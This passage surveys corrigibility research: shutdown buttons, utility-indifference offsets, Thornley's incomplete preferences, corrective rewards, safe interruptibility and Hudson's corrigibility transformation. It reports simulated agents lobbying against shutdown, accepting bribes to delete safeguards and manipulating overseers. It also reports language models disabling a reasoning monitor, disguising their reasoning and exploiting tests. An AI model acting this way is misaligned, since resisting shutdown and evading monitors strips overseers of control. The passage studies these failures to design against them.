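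The agent in Carey and Everitt's own algorithm must keep people vigilant, obey them, and make sure that shutting it down would do no harm on balance, and it maximises its reward within those limits. But the definitions of vigilance and harm use the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it.

Taylor points out two further problems. The first is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers will push the button tomorrow. Somebody offers to pay the agent £1 if the programmers push the button and it stays up, but the agent must pay £1 million if they push it and it goes down. In the worlds where U_N counts, the button never goes down, so the agent sees a 50% chance of a free pound. It accepts, and half the time it loses £1 million.

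The other problem is that people may have a second way to stop the agent, such as bombs, which they might use if the button fails. Suppose running gives the agent a utility of 100, the programmers will try the button half the time, and a bombing reduces the agent's utility to 0. With the button held in the unpressed position, the agent expects only 50. If it can give up 1 unit of utility to persuade the programmers never to use the bombs, it expects 99, so it has a strong reason to manipulate them. The programmers could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic.

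Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the real probability. In the worlds it still considers, whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether people try to press it. Taylor was unsure whether any form of utility indifference could avoid this.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, keeps the offset but calculates it from the situation at the moment of the press. His test case is a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It can build ten cars per step, and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, which changes the reward for each new petrol car to −2. The agent can also build only nine cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

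Without an offset, the agent lobbied for delay at every level of lobbying power above zero. If one step of lobbying delayed the press by two steps or more, the agent put off the press until the end of the run. Holtman could stop the lobbying by adjusting the reward for electric cars after the press, but only by setting it to exactly the right value. At the lobbying power he used for this test, a reward of 2 worked. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

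His offset is

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x),

where x is the state of the world when somebody presses the button. V_N(x) is the utility that an agent with the normal reward function would expect from that point on, and V_S(x) is what an agent with the post-press reward function would expect. Suppose ten steps remain, and ignore the discount that Holtman applies to later rewards. Petrol cars would bring in 200 and electric cars bring in 100, so the offset is 100. The agent gets 200 in total whether or not anyone presses the button. With this offset, it built petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars, and never lobbied, at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reports.

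Soares and colleagues' corrective term is instead an expected value calculated from just before the press, over the worlds in which nobody presses the button. If the agent is certain that a press is coming, those worlds have probability zero and the expected value is undefined. This happened routinely in Holtman's simulation because his agent predicts presses perfectly. When he replaced the undefined values with 0, the agent started lobbying again.

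Holtman also simulated a version of the lottery exploit. In one time step, the agent can build a small arm without penalty and gamble. It makes 20 cars instead of 10 if it wins, but if it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | No offset | Soares and colleagues' term | Holtman's offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 0.4 | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
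| 0.5 | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
| 0.6 | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 0.7 | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

With Holtman's offset, the agent judges the gamble at its true odds, breaking even at a 0.5 chance of winning. This is because the agent has already lost by the time the arm presses the button, and V_N(x) includes the loss. For the same reason, the lottery ticket returns to 99.001. But at a 0.6 chance of winning, the agent takes the gamble and builds the arm with it, so it has a 40% chance of causing its own shutdown. Holtman proposes making such arms expensive and letting the agent take the same gamble without one.

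The offset also doesn't cancel incentives to touch the button that come from the task itself. The agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production in that step by 1%, and left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%.

### What Holtman's agent protects and what it neglects

Soares and colleagues found that the corrective term gives an agent no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. In his model, the reward function is part of the world, and the agent judges its future selves by its present reward function. It therefore avoids rewriting the part that applies after the shutdown button is pressed if the change would alter its later behaviour.

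A large enough offer can persuade the agent to give up this protection. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted its offset. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to about 5,000. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent divert resources to guarding against unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes, and give in to anyone who threatened to change its reward function, even if the threat was not very credible.

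The offset still gives the agent no reason to prepare for a press. In one run, it stopped work in the sixth step to build a faster petrol line, although it knew the press would come before it could use the line. In another, it did not give up one car, which would have prevented a later breakdown in electric car production. After the breakdown, it stopped making cars because each petrol car would have earned −2.

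Holtman's remedy is a second term, which subtracts 10,000 whenever an agent with the post-press reward function could not earn at least 5 from the current state. With this term, the agent paid for the repair. It was also no longer indifferent between a second petrol line it could stop and one it could not. The term doesn't depend on when anyone presses the button, so it gives no incentive to lobby.

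However, it covers only what the post-press reward function measures. If the second line made petrol engines instead of whole cars, the agent would have no incentive to make it stoppable. Holtman also tried only 90% of the offset. The agent then gave some weight to what happened after the press and built the stoppable line, but it also lobbied a little.

The minus sign in the offset caused a stranger failure. Holtman gave the agent a chance to build a machine that would detect an agent with the post-press reward function and obstruct its production of electric cars. The machine would never act against the real agent, which has a combined reward function. But V_S(x) is calculated for an imagined agent that the machine would detect and obstruct, so building the machine lowers V_S(x) and raises the offset. The agent built the machine, then lobbied for an earlier press to collect the larger offset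 sooner. Holtman's improved version calculates both values for imagined agents with the same physical reward function as the real one, so the machine would not detect them.

Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, and a sixth about keeping the equipment it needs after the button is pressed. His proofs show that it acts on the normal reward function before a press and on the other one afterwards, as long as nothing in its world can force or bribe it to change its reward function. The case for the other requirements is weaker, because it relies on people making the button hard to tamper with and on the expectation that an advanced agent would prefer helpers it can redirect. Holtman also acknowledges a later example in which an agent that meets all six requirements still lobbies, for other reasons.

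In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman drops the offset. The agent plans as if its current instructions will never change, and makes a new plan when they do. It gains nothing from interfering with the button in the imagined world it plans for. This is close to causal indifference with q set to 1, and likewise gives the agent no reason to prepare for new instructions.

### An independent rediscovery

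A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* later proposed a similar offset independently. In the example, Bob is walking through London to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. If anyone presses it, a device works out how long each journey would take from where Bob is standing and adjusts his pay to keep his expected earnings the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

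The commenter recognised this as utility indifference with a known modification, which calculates the payment from Bob's situation at the time of the press. This removes the incentive to manage the news. Suppose Bob gets stuck in traffic and is now 50 minutes from the bridge. Under the original corrective term, he could gain by arranging for a press whenever he got stuck, because he would be paid as if he had never been delayed. With the modification, the device calculates the payment from his position in the traffic jam, so a press gains him nothing.

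The commenter thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two goals without giving the agent a reason to control the switch. But Bob will not spend even one extra minute on a route that passes near both landmarks. He can also still have a reason to press the button if pressing it benefits him directly. For example, if a friend bets him £50 that nobody will press it before midnight, he can press it and win the money.

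### A conflict between indifference and sensible bets

The faults of these designs follow a pattern. Some of the agents accept absurd bets, and others interfere with the button when a bet or their work makes it worthwhile. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no design can rule out both faults in every situation. The proof concerns an agent with a utility function U and an event to which it should be indifferent, and uses two conditions:

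- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- Weak indifference: if one action has a higher expected U than another given that the event happens, and also given that it does not, the agent prefers that action, whatever the two actions do to the event's probability.

An agent that violates the second condition may pay to change the probability of the event. In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should not care which wins. It can send a courier to either country, carrying a bet on either country. The courier is a pacifist who will probably persuade the country he visits to surrender. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country. In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

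| | Chance that Northland wins | U if Northland wins | U if Southland wins | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The two conditions produce a circle:

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, and NS has the higher expected utility. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
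2. SS is better than NS by 0.1 whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher expected utility. The agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN is better than SN by 0.1 whoever wins. The agent prefers NN to SN, which brings it back to the start.

The same construction works for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

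Even a less demanding requirement implies weak indifference when combined with sane pure bets. Suppose the agent only has to be indifferent between two actions when they have the same expected utility given the event and the same expected utility without it. Let A be an action with higher expected utility than B in both cases, and let C be an action with the same expected utilities as A that makes the event exactly as likely as B does. The agent must prefer C to B by sane pure bets, and must be indifferent between A and C by the requirement above. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers A to B.

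### Which condition a designer could give up

An ordinary expected utility maximiser gives up weak indifference. It chooses NS or SN and pays the courier's fee because the courier's visit makes its bet likely to win. In the shutdown problem, the same reasoning leads an agent to pay to control the button.

An agent with the corrective term does not make sane pure bets. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives the example of a bet in a sealed container that stays closed until long after the button has been pressed or left alone. The bet creates one paperclip if nobody pressed the button and destroys a million if somebody did. The bet cannot affect whether the button is pressed, but the agent accepts it however likely a press is. If Northland's victory stands for "no press", the agent considers only its utility if Northland wins and chooses NN, which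 is actually worth 0.1. An agent using causal indifference with equal weights values NN and SS at 0.5 each and the other two actions at 0.4, so it also chooses an action worth 0.1.

An agent with Holtman's offset refuses the sealed bet, because V_N(x) includes the paperclips that the agent would lose. But the design violates weak indifference, since the agent would press its own button to win a large enough bet. It also violates sane pure bets. In one example, the agent built a petrol line that it knew it would never use.

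Giving up sane pure bets may not be much of a loss. A commenter on the proof imagines an AI meant to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence quickly and also makes people love the AI too much to shut it down. Neither plan has any real chance of leading to the shutdown button being pressed. The virus scores higher, so sane pure bets requires the AI to prefer it. This is a strong objection to requiring the condition in general, though it doesn't make the sealed bet any more acceptable.

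Another commenter proposed an agent that cares only about the worlds in which nobody presses its shutdown button. Someone replied that this agent would bet a million dollars against one cent that the button would not be pressed. The commenter accepted this, and didn't want an AI with a shutdown button to plan for its own success after a press. Their disagreement depends on what the agent can bet. An agent that can lose only its own working budget does limited harm by betting badly, but one that manages other people's money or safety could do a great deal of harm.

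A third suggestion was to let the agent toss a coin between NS and SN. Northland then has an even chance of winning, and the agent expects 0.8 whoever wins. None of the four original actions is better in both cases, so weak indifference permits the coin toss. But this solution depends on the example's symmetry, and the agent's preferences among the four original actions would still be circular.

Others questioned the goal of indifference itself. One commenter argued that an agent should want to shut down if its users want it to. Another replied that if such an agent also wanted to keep running, it would have an incentive to make its users want that too, either by being helpful or by deceiving them about how helpful it is.

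The paper containing the proof recommends looking for designs that violate one or both conditions in limited ways that do little harm. Accepting circular preferences would be worse, because someone could charge the agent a small fee for each of the four swaps and leave it where it began.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes dropping completeness, one of the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, when an agent compares runs of different lengths. His agent has preferences between runs that end in shutdown at the same time, but not between runs that end at different times.

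Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If a traveller is indifferent between Cardiff and Bangkok, a £1 discount on the Cardiff trip makes them choose Cardiff. If they can't rank the two trips, they still can't after the discount, although they prefer the discounted Cardiff trip to the same trip at full price. An agent that lacks a preference therefore doesn't need the exact balance between two values that an offset requires, where a small error gives the agent an incentive to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button.

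The agent also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under Thornley's rule, it prefers one action to another if the first gives at least as good a result for every possible shutdown time and a better result for at least one. Suppose blocking the shutdown button would reduce the agent's utility by 1. If nobody shuts it down, it gets 99 with blocking instead of 100, and if somebody shuts it down halfway through, it gets 49 instead of 50. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone, however much blocking would lengthen its expected run.

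This rule is a form of weak indifference, so the impossibility proof shows its drawback. If the two victories in the war example are treated as two shutdown times, the agent prefers SS to NS and NN to SN. It has no preference between NN and NS, or between SS and SN, because each is better for one victory and worse for the other. The agent's preferences are no longer circular, but the rule eliminates NS and SN and leaves the two actions worth only 0.1. Such an agent can't be relied on to make sensible bets about when it will be shut down.

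The rule also doesn't deter the agent from interfering with shutdown when doing so wouldn't lower its utility. Nor does it deter the agent when blocking the button would raise its utility if the run is short and lower it if the run is long, because the agent then has no preference either way and might block the button.

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is that a trader could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the agent has a long run worth 100 and has no preference between it and some short run. It may swap the long run for the short one, then swap the short run for a long run worth 99, which is worse than what it started with. The agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. To do this, it has to keep a record of its past choices, but it doesn't have to rank long runs against short ones.

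### The DReST reward

Thornley's method for training such an agent is a reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". A trajectory is one complete run. The agent goes through a series of short runs, and in each of them it can influence how long it lasts, for example by pressing a button that delays shutdown. Apart from a factor that is the same for every length, its reward for a run is

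λⁿ · c/m.

Here c is what the agent achieved, m is the most it could have achieved in a run of that length, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length in the series, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m normalises the reward. If the agent can collect at most 3 coins in a short run and 6 in a long one, an ordinary reward would favour the long run. Under DReST, collecting the maximum scores 1 in either run. The agent still has a reason to collect as many coins as it can in whichever run it has chosen.

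The factor λⁿ makes the agent vary its choice. Suppose there are two runs in the series, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the most it can. If it picks the same length both times, it earns 1 and then 0.9, or 1.9 in total. If it picks between the two lengths at random with equal probability, the second run has an even chance of repeating the first run's length, and the expected total is 1.95. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate, and an even random choice is the best it can do.

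Thornley and his colleagues used this reward to train simple agents to collect coins in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The agents learned to collect coins effectively in runs of each length and to choose between the lengths at random. Choosing at random is evidence that an agent has no preference between the lengths, but it doesn't show that the agent would refuse to give something up to change when it is shut down. For that, the agent must also follow the rule for uncertain prospects.

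DReST is easier to apply to current systems than the offsets, because it changes the training reward and doesn't require an explicit utility function. Another commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argued that these mathematical problems have so far been almost irrelevant to how agents built from language models behave. The impossibility proof would apply to such an agent only if its preferences were consistent enough to satisfy or violate the two conditions.

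## Changing an agent's goal without giving it a stake in the change

Shutdown is an extreme change of goal. A designer may also want to switch an agent from one task to another, or make its reward depend on something it can affect. As with the shutdown button, the agent may then have a reason to influence which goal it gets. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare several solutions using the example of the robot that gives out wristbands at a concert venue and later serves drinks there.

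### Why the robot gives everyone a wristband

In the full version of the example, half of the guests are old enough to drink, and the robot loses a point each time it asks for ID. As before, judging age by looks is right two thirds of the time, and the robot gains a point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses one for serving a guest who doesn't. Humans check 1% of guests, correct any wristband decision the robot got wrong, and deduct a point for each error.

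The bar reward has the form

R = I_X · R₁ + (1 − I_X) · R₀,

where X is the event that the guest has a wristband, and I_X is 1 if X happens and 0 if it does not. R₁ awards a point for a drink and R₀ takes one away. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of sum a compound reward and require its events to be unriggable. The robot breaks that requirement because it decides who gets a wristband.

Its expected score depends on how the guest looks:

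- If it gives a wristband to an old-looking guest, there is a 1/300 chance that the guest is underage and a human checks them. The robot then loses a point and serves no drink. Otherwise it gains a point, so the total is 299/300 − 1/300 = 298/300.
- If it gives a wristband to a young-looking guest, the chance of a correction is 2/300, and the total is 298/300 − 2/300 = 296/300.
- If it withholds a wristband from a young-looking guest, there is a 1/300 chance that a human finds the guest is old enough. The robot loses a point but regains it by serving the guest, so the total is 0.

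Half of the guests look old, so sorting them by appearance earns the robot an average of 149/300 per guest, while giving everyone a wristband earns 99/100. The incentive to give everyone a wristband comes from the two parts of the reward together. A robot with only the door penalties would sort guests by appearance, and one with only the bar reward would correctly serve whoever had a wristband.

If the venue raised the penalty for a wrong wristband, the robot would keep giving wristbands to everyone until the penalty reached 249 points. After that, it would ask every young-looking guest for ID.

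### The policy counterfactual

One solution makes the bar reward depend on what would have happened if the robot had behaved differently. The designer chooses a default policy, π₀, and replaces X with Y, the event that the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had followed π₀. After a history h, the probability of Y is

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) · P(X | s, π₀),

where the sum runs over the possible starting states s, and the new reward is I_Y · R₁ + (1 − I_Y) · R₀. The robot's actions can reveal the starting state but cannot change it, and the second factor uses π₀ instead of the robot's own policy. Y is therefore unriggable even if X is not.

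Armstrong and O'Rourke use "always ask for ID" as the default. Under that policy, adults get wristbands and minors don't, so I_Y is the probability that the guest is an adult, given what the robot has seen. Serving an old-looking guest is worth about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and serving a young-looking one about −1/3. Giving a young-looking guest a wristband doesn't change whether they are an adult, so the robot gains nothing and risks the penalty. Instead, it judges guests by appearance and serves those it believes are adults. The default policy would score badly, but this doesn't matter because the robot never follows it.

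The designer needs a default under which X gives the right answer, and a model that can predict what would have happened under that default. The reward also no longer depends on the actual wristband. If the manager takes a wristband from an adult who has drunk too much, the robot can still earn points by serving that adult. The method is therefore unsuitable when people want to control the agent through X.

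### The causal counterfactual

The causal counterfactual restores this control by using two unriggable events as stand-ins. Y₁ stands for X and Y₀ for its absence, and the reward becomes

I_Y₁ · R₁ + I_Y₀ · R₀.

Three conditions apply:

- Y₁ is never more probable than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely, and the same holds for Y₀ and the absence of X.
- Each stand-in is independent of the reward attached to it.
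- The agent can never rule out both stand-ins.

Once X is certain not to happen, the first condition makes Y₁ impossible, and the agent maximises R₀. Once X is certain to happen, the agent maximises R₁.

For the robot, Y₁ is the event that a human checks the guest and the guest is an adult, and Y₀ is the event that a human checks the guest and the guest is underage. A young-looking guest has a 1/300 chance of being a checked adult. A checked adult ends up with a wristband whatever the robot does, so the robot expects 1/300 of a point from the bar either way, and only the door penalty affects its choice. At the bar, a guest with a wristband cannot be a checked minor, because the human would have removed the wristband. The robot therefore serves anyone with a wristband, since doing so can gain points but not lose them.

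The table gives the robot's expected score for a young-looking guest.

| Bar reward depends on | Give a wristband | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wristband | 296/300 | 0 |
| Wristband under the default policy | −2/300 | 0 |
| Stand-in events | −1/300 | 0 |

This method needs a random process that the agent can neither predict nor influence, like the hidden event that jams the button in Taylor's version of causal indifference. It also shrinks the bar reward, because only 1% of guests count. Serving an old-looking guest with a wristband is now worth 2/299, or about 0.007, so the robot would stop serving if the effort of serving each drink subtracted 0.01 from its reward. The designer can multiply the bar reward by 100 to compensate. At the door, this adds the same amount to the value of giving a wristband and of withholding one, so it doesn't bring the cheating back.

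### Corrective rewards

Instead of making one reward depend on events, a designer may want the agent to pursue reward R until time t and a different reward, R′, afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this with a one-off payment just after the switch, which they call a corrective reward:

C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, h).

Here h is the history up to that point. V*(R, h) is the most R the agent could expect if it kept pursuing R, and V(R′, h) is the amount of R′ it expects from its own policy. The agent maximises R′ + C.

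Theorem 17 states that such an agent acts optimally for R up to time t and optimally for R′ afterwards. Before the switch, the agent's expected total is

E[V(R′, h)] + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, h)] = E[V*(R, h)].

The R′ terms cancel, so the agent plans as if it would keep pursuing R. After the switch, the agent has already received C, and its actions can affect only R′.

Suppose the robot switches from the door penalties to the bar reward when it leaves the door. If it gives a young-looking guest a wristband and nobody corrects it, the guest will earn it 1 point at the bar, but C is 0 − 1 = −1, so the total is 0. If a human removes the wristband, the total is −1. The robot therefore expects −2/300 from giving the wristband and −1/300 from withholding it, so it sorts guests by appearance. At the bar, it then serves everyone who has a wristband.

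Holtman's offset for the car factory has the same form, with a button press in place of a fixed time. It also shares the drawback that the agent doesn't prepare for its next goal. While the robot is still working on the door, it won't carry glasses to the bar if this raises its chance of a penalty even slightly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. They suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the expected R′, where ε is a small positive number. Before the switch, the agent then maximises V*(R, h) + ε · V(R′, h), which gives it a small stake in R′. They expect the agent to still behave as Theorem 17 describes, but this requires ε to be small enough. For a young-looking guest, the extra term is worth ε × 298/300 if the robot gives a wristband and ε × 1/300 if it doesn't. If ε exceeds 1/297,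 or about 0.0034, the gap between these values outweighs the difference in penalties, and the robot gives everyone a wristband again.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

A corrective reward can also compensate an agent when its goal stays the same but somebody overrides its actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, people shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

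They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After an action that earns r and leads to state s′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

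- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action the agent actually takes.

We can set γ, the factor that discounts later rewards, to 1 here. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and being shut down is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best available action, so the robot goes out. Sarsa averages over what actually happens and values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays in. Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, uses the action the robot would have chosen for itself, so the value is 1 again.

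The interrupted Sarsa robot should receive a corrective reward equal to the difference in value between the action it would have chosen and the one it was forced to take (1 here), scaled by the learning rate. Q-learning needs no correction because its estimate doesn't depend on the policy the robot follows. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the general idea as having the agent update after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

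This works only if the interruption replaces the agent's action. If the robot's program treated the shutdown as an event in its environment, like the rain, Q-learning would also learn that going outside brings less reward. Orseau and Armstrong therefore build the interruption into the agent. When somebody presses the button, the program switches to a fixed interruption policy with a probability that rises towards 1 over time. The probability must start lower because a robot that people always interrupted outside could never learn what it can do there.

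The guarantee covers the agent's behavior only after unlimited learning, so interruptions may still bias the agent before then. Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. That agent is a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption, although no computer could run it. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the approach requires a world model that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signal.

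How an agent responds to interruptions depends on whether its estimates include the modified actions. Researchers first explained the difference between the algorithms by whether they learn about the policy they are following, as Sarsa does, or about another one, as Q-learning does. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this isn't the deciding factor, since a version of Sarsa that learns about its own intended policy also ignores interruptions.

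Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safe. Langlois and Everitt's analysis is discouraging for methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward. These methods favor any policy that avoids interruptions, whether by hiding from the supervisor or by making the agent look harmless. Another drawback of ignoring modifications is that the agent won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors. If people interrupt an agent at 2 a.m. every night, they would want it to prepare for the interruption, which Orseau and Armstrong think may require a completely different solution.

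### Agents that influence their own reward learning

An agent may also have to learn its goal while it acts, perhaps by asking people what they want. In the earlier example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that a banker earns 10 and a doctor 1. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under either goal.

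The child still asks her, because becoming a banker is worth 9 after the penalty and becoming a doctor is worth only 1. Asking the father would have scored higher under both goals, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a certain loss under every goal. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the goals would make the agent accept such a loss.

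*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a more practical example. A bot controls access to the secret parts of a forum and earns a reward for admitting entitled users. It checks whether users are entitled by asking for a password, so it can earn more by telling them the password.

The proposed fix is again a policy counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward somebody would have written had the agent never been turned on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The same construction makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, as long as the designer can specify the default policy and the agent can estimate what would happen under that policy.

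Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. An agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's goal is whichever one the mother would name, which counts as the correct goal in the experiment.

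| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its score on the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random, but always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

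In the first case, the agent knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and ask her before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer it already knows. In the third, the process is unriggable, but the agent can still choose whichever parent is more convenient to ask. The experiment's definition of the correct goal favours the counterfactual agent, so the scores are weak evidence of which parent the agent should listen to. The needless question and the refusal to ask are stronger evidence of a fault, because the agent knew both parents' answers in advance.

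Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process produces the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, but the goals in that equivalent process may be strange. In the third case, for example, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the problem to people whose preferences change. It models a person's preferences as a family of reward functions, and the AI's actions can affect which one the person holds. The same event can then be good by the person's earlier preferences and bad by their later ones. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may reward an AI for influencing people in questionable ways.

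### Goals that accept updates

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. So designers who want to correct an agent later can't rely on making its goal impossible to influence. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, revised in August 2026) instead tries to ensure the agent gains nothing by refusing a correction.

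The method first gives the agent the option of refusing any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates by other means. Next, it replaces the agent's goal with a new reward for each action a:

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them.

Q(s, a, refuse) is the long-run value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and δ is any positive number. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action and cares about no later reward.

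Suppose an agent is walking to a target worth 100 and must cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can first make a detour, which reduces its utility by 5, to press a button that disables the tile. If δ is 1, the values are as follows.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 50 | 101 |
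| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 95 | 95 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 95 | 96 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. The size of δ doesn't matter, whereas the value of shutdown did in the earlier designs. The agent earns δ for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

Hudson proves that the transformation makes an agent with almost any goal accept updates to that goal, without reducing its performance before the first update request. The proof covers goals that place no value on which goal the agent has, and it assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not its goal. The agent chooses the best actions for a world in which its goal never changes. Like agents with some of the earlier designs, it should therefore accept bad bets that its goal will stay the same, and it has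 no reason to prepare for a new one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward, maximised as a discounted sum, can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where an agent can shut down, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. The proof assumes that tampering permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any it could otherwise receive. It does not apply to Hudson's agent, because that agent receives its reward before tampering could take effect and ignores the future.

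An agent could also resist this temptation by judging every future by its current goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Everitt, Filan and colleagues that self-modification is harmless for such agents. But if people's ability to enforce a goal hinders such an agent, the agent has an incentive to interfere with them. Hudson's transformation is meant to remove this incentive.

One gridworld experiment had an authorised and an unauthorised source of shutdown requests, and the agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised one. Hudson's transformation usually produced this behaviour, while ordinary training, bonuses for accepting updates and forced acceptance almost never did. In a second experiment, an agent given a large bonus for updates ignored ripe fruit next to it and went looking for the supervised unripe fruit that would trigger an update.

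Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of runs. When the prompt described the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests in 92% of runs, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged. The experiment shows that models can follow the new goal when it is described in a prompt, but it doesn't show that training would instil it.

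Training would need accurate estimates of what happens when the agent refuses an update, even though the agent learns to accept updates. Hudson suggests letting some accepted updates fail to take effect during training, so that the agent sees the results. The predictor might also steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict, and Hudson proposes making two predictors compete to prevent this. As with utility indifference, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking an update if doing so doesn't reduce its utility, so the designers have to make sure that any interference with the update channel reduces it at least slightly.

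## Weighing rival hypotheses about the right goal

When an agent is unsure of its goal, as in the earlier example of paperclips and staples, its choices depend on the arbitrary scale of each candidate utility function. Philosophers have the same problem when they ask what a person should do when unsure which moral theory is true.

To adapt an example from Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, suppose an agent in an empty universe can create either one person with welfare 10 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. It assigns probability 0.99 to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, and 0.01 to total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. If the agent uses the welfare figures as utilities, creating the single person has utility 10 under both theories. Creating the thousand people has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99,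 so the agent creates them because of a theory it considers almost certainly false.

Armstrong then adds "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average welfare by 2 to the power of the population. If the agent can also create ten thousand people, this theory determines the agent's choice even if the agent assigns it a probability of only 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰.

### Loudness

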